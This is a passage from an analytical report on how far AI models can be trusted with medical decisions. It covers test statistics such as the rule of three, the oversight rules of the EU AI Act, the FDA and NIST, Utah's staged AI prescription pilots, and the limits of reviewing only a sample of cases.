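After n representative tests with no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n when that bound is small, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Supporting a claim of no more than one failure in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. A clinic with 50 requests a day would need 60 working days to collect that many cases. One failure among them would raise the bound to about 4.7/n.

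The clinic's model gets 40% of atypical cases wrong, but it would still have a 5% chance of passing 100 representative cases without an error, because only about five of them would be atypical. A test of ten atypical cases would reveal the weakness more reliably, since the model would have only a 0.6% chance of getting all ten right.

Representative cases and deliberately atypical ones therefore serve different purposes. The clinic can measure the error rate on each set separately, then weight the two rates by how often each kind of case arrives. It should use paired tests for the atypical set. If the model makes no errors on 3,000 representative cases, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on its overall error rate. But only about 150 of those cases are atypical, so the upper bound on its error rate for atypical cases is 2%, which is 20 times higher.

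The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and that the model stays the same. Requests written by the same few physicians may all phrase a deciding fact in the same way, so 3,000 of them would provide less evidence than 3,000 independent requests. After an update to the model, earlier tests no longer count, at least for any behaviour that the update might have changed.

### What existing frameworks require

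The EU AI Act has the most detailed legal requirements. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness and sorting emergency patients by urgency. For these uses, Article 14 requires developers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an answer and stop the system.

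These duties don't apply yet. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, explains that an amending regulation gave high-risk uses on the register 16 more months, until 2 December 2027, but did not change the duties on risk management, data governance and human oversight. The deadline is August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". She thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive and that the EU has only given itself more time.

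Article 14 requires an organisation to have reviewers but sets no minimum for the share of errors they must catch (c in the cost formula). Awareness of automation bias is also a modest safeguard, since even the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial did worse with flawed advice.

In the United States, a 2016 law exempts some software that supports clinical decisions from regulation as a medical device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) last revised its guidance on the exemption in January 2026. To qualify, the software must advise a health professional and must not analyse medical images. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so as not to rely primarily on the software. This last condition is meant to let a person check the answer before it does harm. The clinic's model wouldn't qualify if it renewed prescriptions itself.

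The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. It groups its recommendations under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. They include documenting how far test results generalise, considering alternatives that don't use AI, and having a way to switch off a system that behaves unacceptably.

| Question | Where the frameworks cover it |
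|---|---|
| Deciding facts | Utah's list of checks for prescription renewals |
| Frequency of atypical cases | Nothing direct; the AI Act requires representative data, and NIST recommends recording the limits of test results |
| Checks before harm | Article 14 of the AI Act; the FDA's condition on independent review |
| Cost and reversibility | Article 7 of the AI Act; Canada's impact assessment |
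| Present decision-maker | NIST's recommendation to consider alternatives without AI |
| Tests | The AI Act's rules on risk management and accuracy; NIST's "measure" heading |
| Widening autonomy in stages | Utah's pilots |

The gap in the second row matters because the frequency of atypical cases is the most important factor in the clinic's example. An organisation could meet most of these requirements with a good average score on representative data without learning that its model fails in 40% of atypical cases.

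### Staged autonomy in Utah

A Utah state office can temporarily waive some state regulations so that companies can try out AI. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in the state in which an AI issues new prescriptions for acne. Adults with mild to moderate acne fill in a questionnaire and scan their face with a phone. The AI can choose only from preapproved treatments that patients apply to the skin, and severe cases go to a human doctor.

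ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

| Stage | Patients | Review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI issues the prescription, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | The rest | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect |

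Other accounts differ in the details, but in all of them review moves from before the decision to after it, and then from every case to a sample. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* describes a second stage of about 500 more patients, which would bring the total to 600.

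To move up a stage, the company needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events, and written approval from the state. The first two conditions are weaker than they sound. The clinic's lisinopril model is wrong in 2.95% of cases, so it would agree about 97% of the time with a physician who was always right, and would probably pass. If 5% of cases were atypical, a model could get all of them wrong and still reach 95% by getting every typical case right. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the AI's recommendations before the launch. It matters which patients were in the remainder, but the published accounts don't identify them.

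If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the upper bound on the rate is 3%. With 500 patients it is 0.6%, which would still be compatible with about 60 serious events if 10,000 people then used the app. We expect far fewer from acne creams because of decades of experience with the drugs, and the pilot adds little to that evidence. The company's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that it had also tested the system on more than 10,000 cases beforehand. If those cases were representative and the AI made no dangerous errors in them, the upper bound on the rate of such errors would be 0.03%, but he gave no error count.

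The strongest safeguard is therefore the short list of treatments, because it limits how much harm any error can do. That protection won't extend to other drugs the company adds. KSL reports that Nolla is exploring birth control, where missing a decisive fact is more dangerous. For example, some contraceptive pills raise the risk of stroke in women who have migraines with visual disturbances. A good record with acne creams would be almost no evidence that the AI asks about migraines and acts on the answer.

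Utah's older pilot, with Doctronic, partly addresses this. A physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs before the AI can prescribe that class on its own (Dinsmore, *The Chatbot Will See You Now*). Counting by class makes sense because the facts that decide a renewal differ between classes, though 250 renewals without an error still leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. The AI may not start new prescriptions, change a treatment or handle controlled substances, and it must pass complex or conflicting cases to a physician.

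In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason at that stage of the pilot, but it doesn't cover later stages, when physicians review fewer renewals. The consumer group Public Citizen raised this objection in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), which warns that human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the incidents reported in the pilot posed no more than a minor-to-moderate risk to patients, which is encouraging, although they were reported during a period of close review.

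Federal law is less settled. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that states can waive their own rules but not federal ones, and that the acne app may count as a medical device. The app analyses photographs of patients' faces and deals with patients directly, so it seems to fall outside the FDA's exemption for decision support. In July, the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it didn't plan to intervene in the Doctronic pilot.

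Utah has kept some control through the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) with Nolla. The agreement states that the state doesn't endorse the product, and it bars the company from disclaiming liability for physical harm that the AI's output causes. The liability term gives the company a financial reason to look for errors that the required reviews would miss.

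### What a sample could miss

A 10% sample will usually catch common errors but can easily miss rare ones. If the app issues 1,000 prescriptions in a month and 30 are wrong, the physician should see about three of them. If only three are wrong, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that the sample contains none. It would take 22 dangerous errors for the sample to have a 90% chance of including at least one. The separate review of side effects can catch errors the sample misses, but only after a patient has been harmed and has reported it.

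Even a physician who reviewed the case would miss some errors, because the physician sees the same photographs and questionnaire answers that the AI used. If the patient has a relevant condition that the questionnaire didn't cover, the prescription looks correct. A patient may also become pregnant after the review, and some acne creams aren't suitable in pregnancy. Nolla's weekly check-ins could catch this if they include a question about pregnancy.

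A sample of prescriptions also leaves out people who didn't get one. If the AI wrongly turns away patients whose skin looks unusual in photographs, perhaps because few similar photographs were in its training data, their cases may never reach a reviewer. Physicians would have to sample refusals as well as prescriptions to find these errors.

Samples are also slow to reveal a change in the mix of cases. Suppose a physician checks 20 cases a week and the error rate jumps from 3% to 9%, as it did for the clinic when atypical cases rose to 20%. The expected number of errors in the weekly sample rises from 0.6 to 1.8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Over four weeks, the expected numbers are 2.4 and 7.2, so the clinic would probably notice after about a month.

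A sample that deliberately includes atypical patients would be more useful for the same effort. Of 1,000 prescriptions, perhaps 50 involve an atypical patient, and a random sample of 100 contains about five of them. If a program can identify the likely atypical cases from the record, the physician could instead review all 50, plus 50 chosen at random from the rest. The random half is still necessary because it may reveal decisive facts that nobody thought to look for.

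### Three tasks

The same questions give very different answers for a proof with a checker, a summary for an expert, and triage without supervision.

A mathematical proof is valid if each step follows from the ones before it, and a program such as Lean checks every step before anyone relies on the result. In the cost formula, c is almost 1 and R is tiny, so the error rate hardly matters. The formal statement in Lean may still differ from the theorem people wanted, so a mathematician has to check it, but it is usually far shorter than the proof. This task can therefore tolerate judgement by association almost completely, and the model can search for a proof alone.

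A summary is harder to assess. Suppose the model condenses a 200-page medical record for a specialist who will decide on surgery. The specialist would probably notice a statement that makes no medical sense, and can check anything doubtful against the record. It is harder to notice that the summary has left out an old reaction to an anaesthetic. So c is high for false statements and low for missing facts, and the missing facts are likely to be the unusual ones.

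The hospital can raise c for omissions by having an ordinary program copy the deciding facts, such as allergies, current drugs and past reactions, word for word from the record and put them above the summary. The specialist can then use the summary for an overview and check the record itself for anything that would change the decision. With these precautions the task can tolerate the weakness, but only while specialists keep opening the record. They may stop because the summaries are usually good, so the hospital should measure how often they open it.

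Unsupervised triage, in which a model decides which emergency patients can wait and nobody checks, does badly on nearly every question. Much of the purpose of triage is to find atypical cases, such as an anxious patient with a clot in the lung. A patient sent to the waiting room can die before anyone discovers the mistake. If missing an emergency is 1,000 times as bad as having a nurse look at a patient unnecessarily, the model should decide alone only when it is more than 99.9% sure that the patient can wait. By the rule of three, a hospital would need to see no errors in about 3,000 atypical patients to support an error rate of at most one in 1,000 among them. If such patients make up 5% of arrivals, the hospital would have to follow about 60,000 patients.

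Where a trained nurse is available, the evidence doesn't currently support letting a model decide alone who can safely wait. The best argument for doing so is o1's lead over two physicians at triage in Boston, but that test didn't cover this decision.

A hospital could still give the model part of the task by letting it raise a patient's urgency but never lower it. A missed clot would then be no worse than it would have been without the model, provided that nurses assess each patient as carefully as before. Patients moved up without good reason would make others wait longer, so the hospital would have to count needless upgrades as well as emergencies caught. If both figures remained acceptable over several thousand patients, the hospital might then let the model lower the urgency of the most minor complaints, with a nurse reviewing each decision before the patient leaves.
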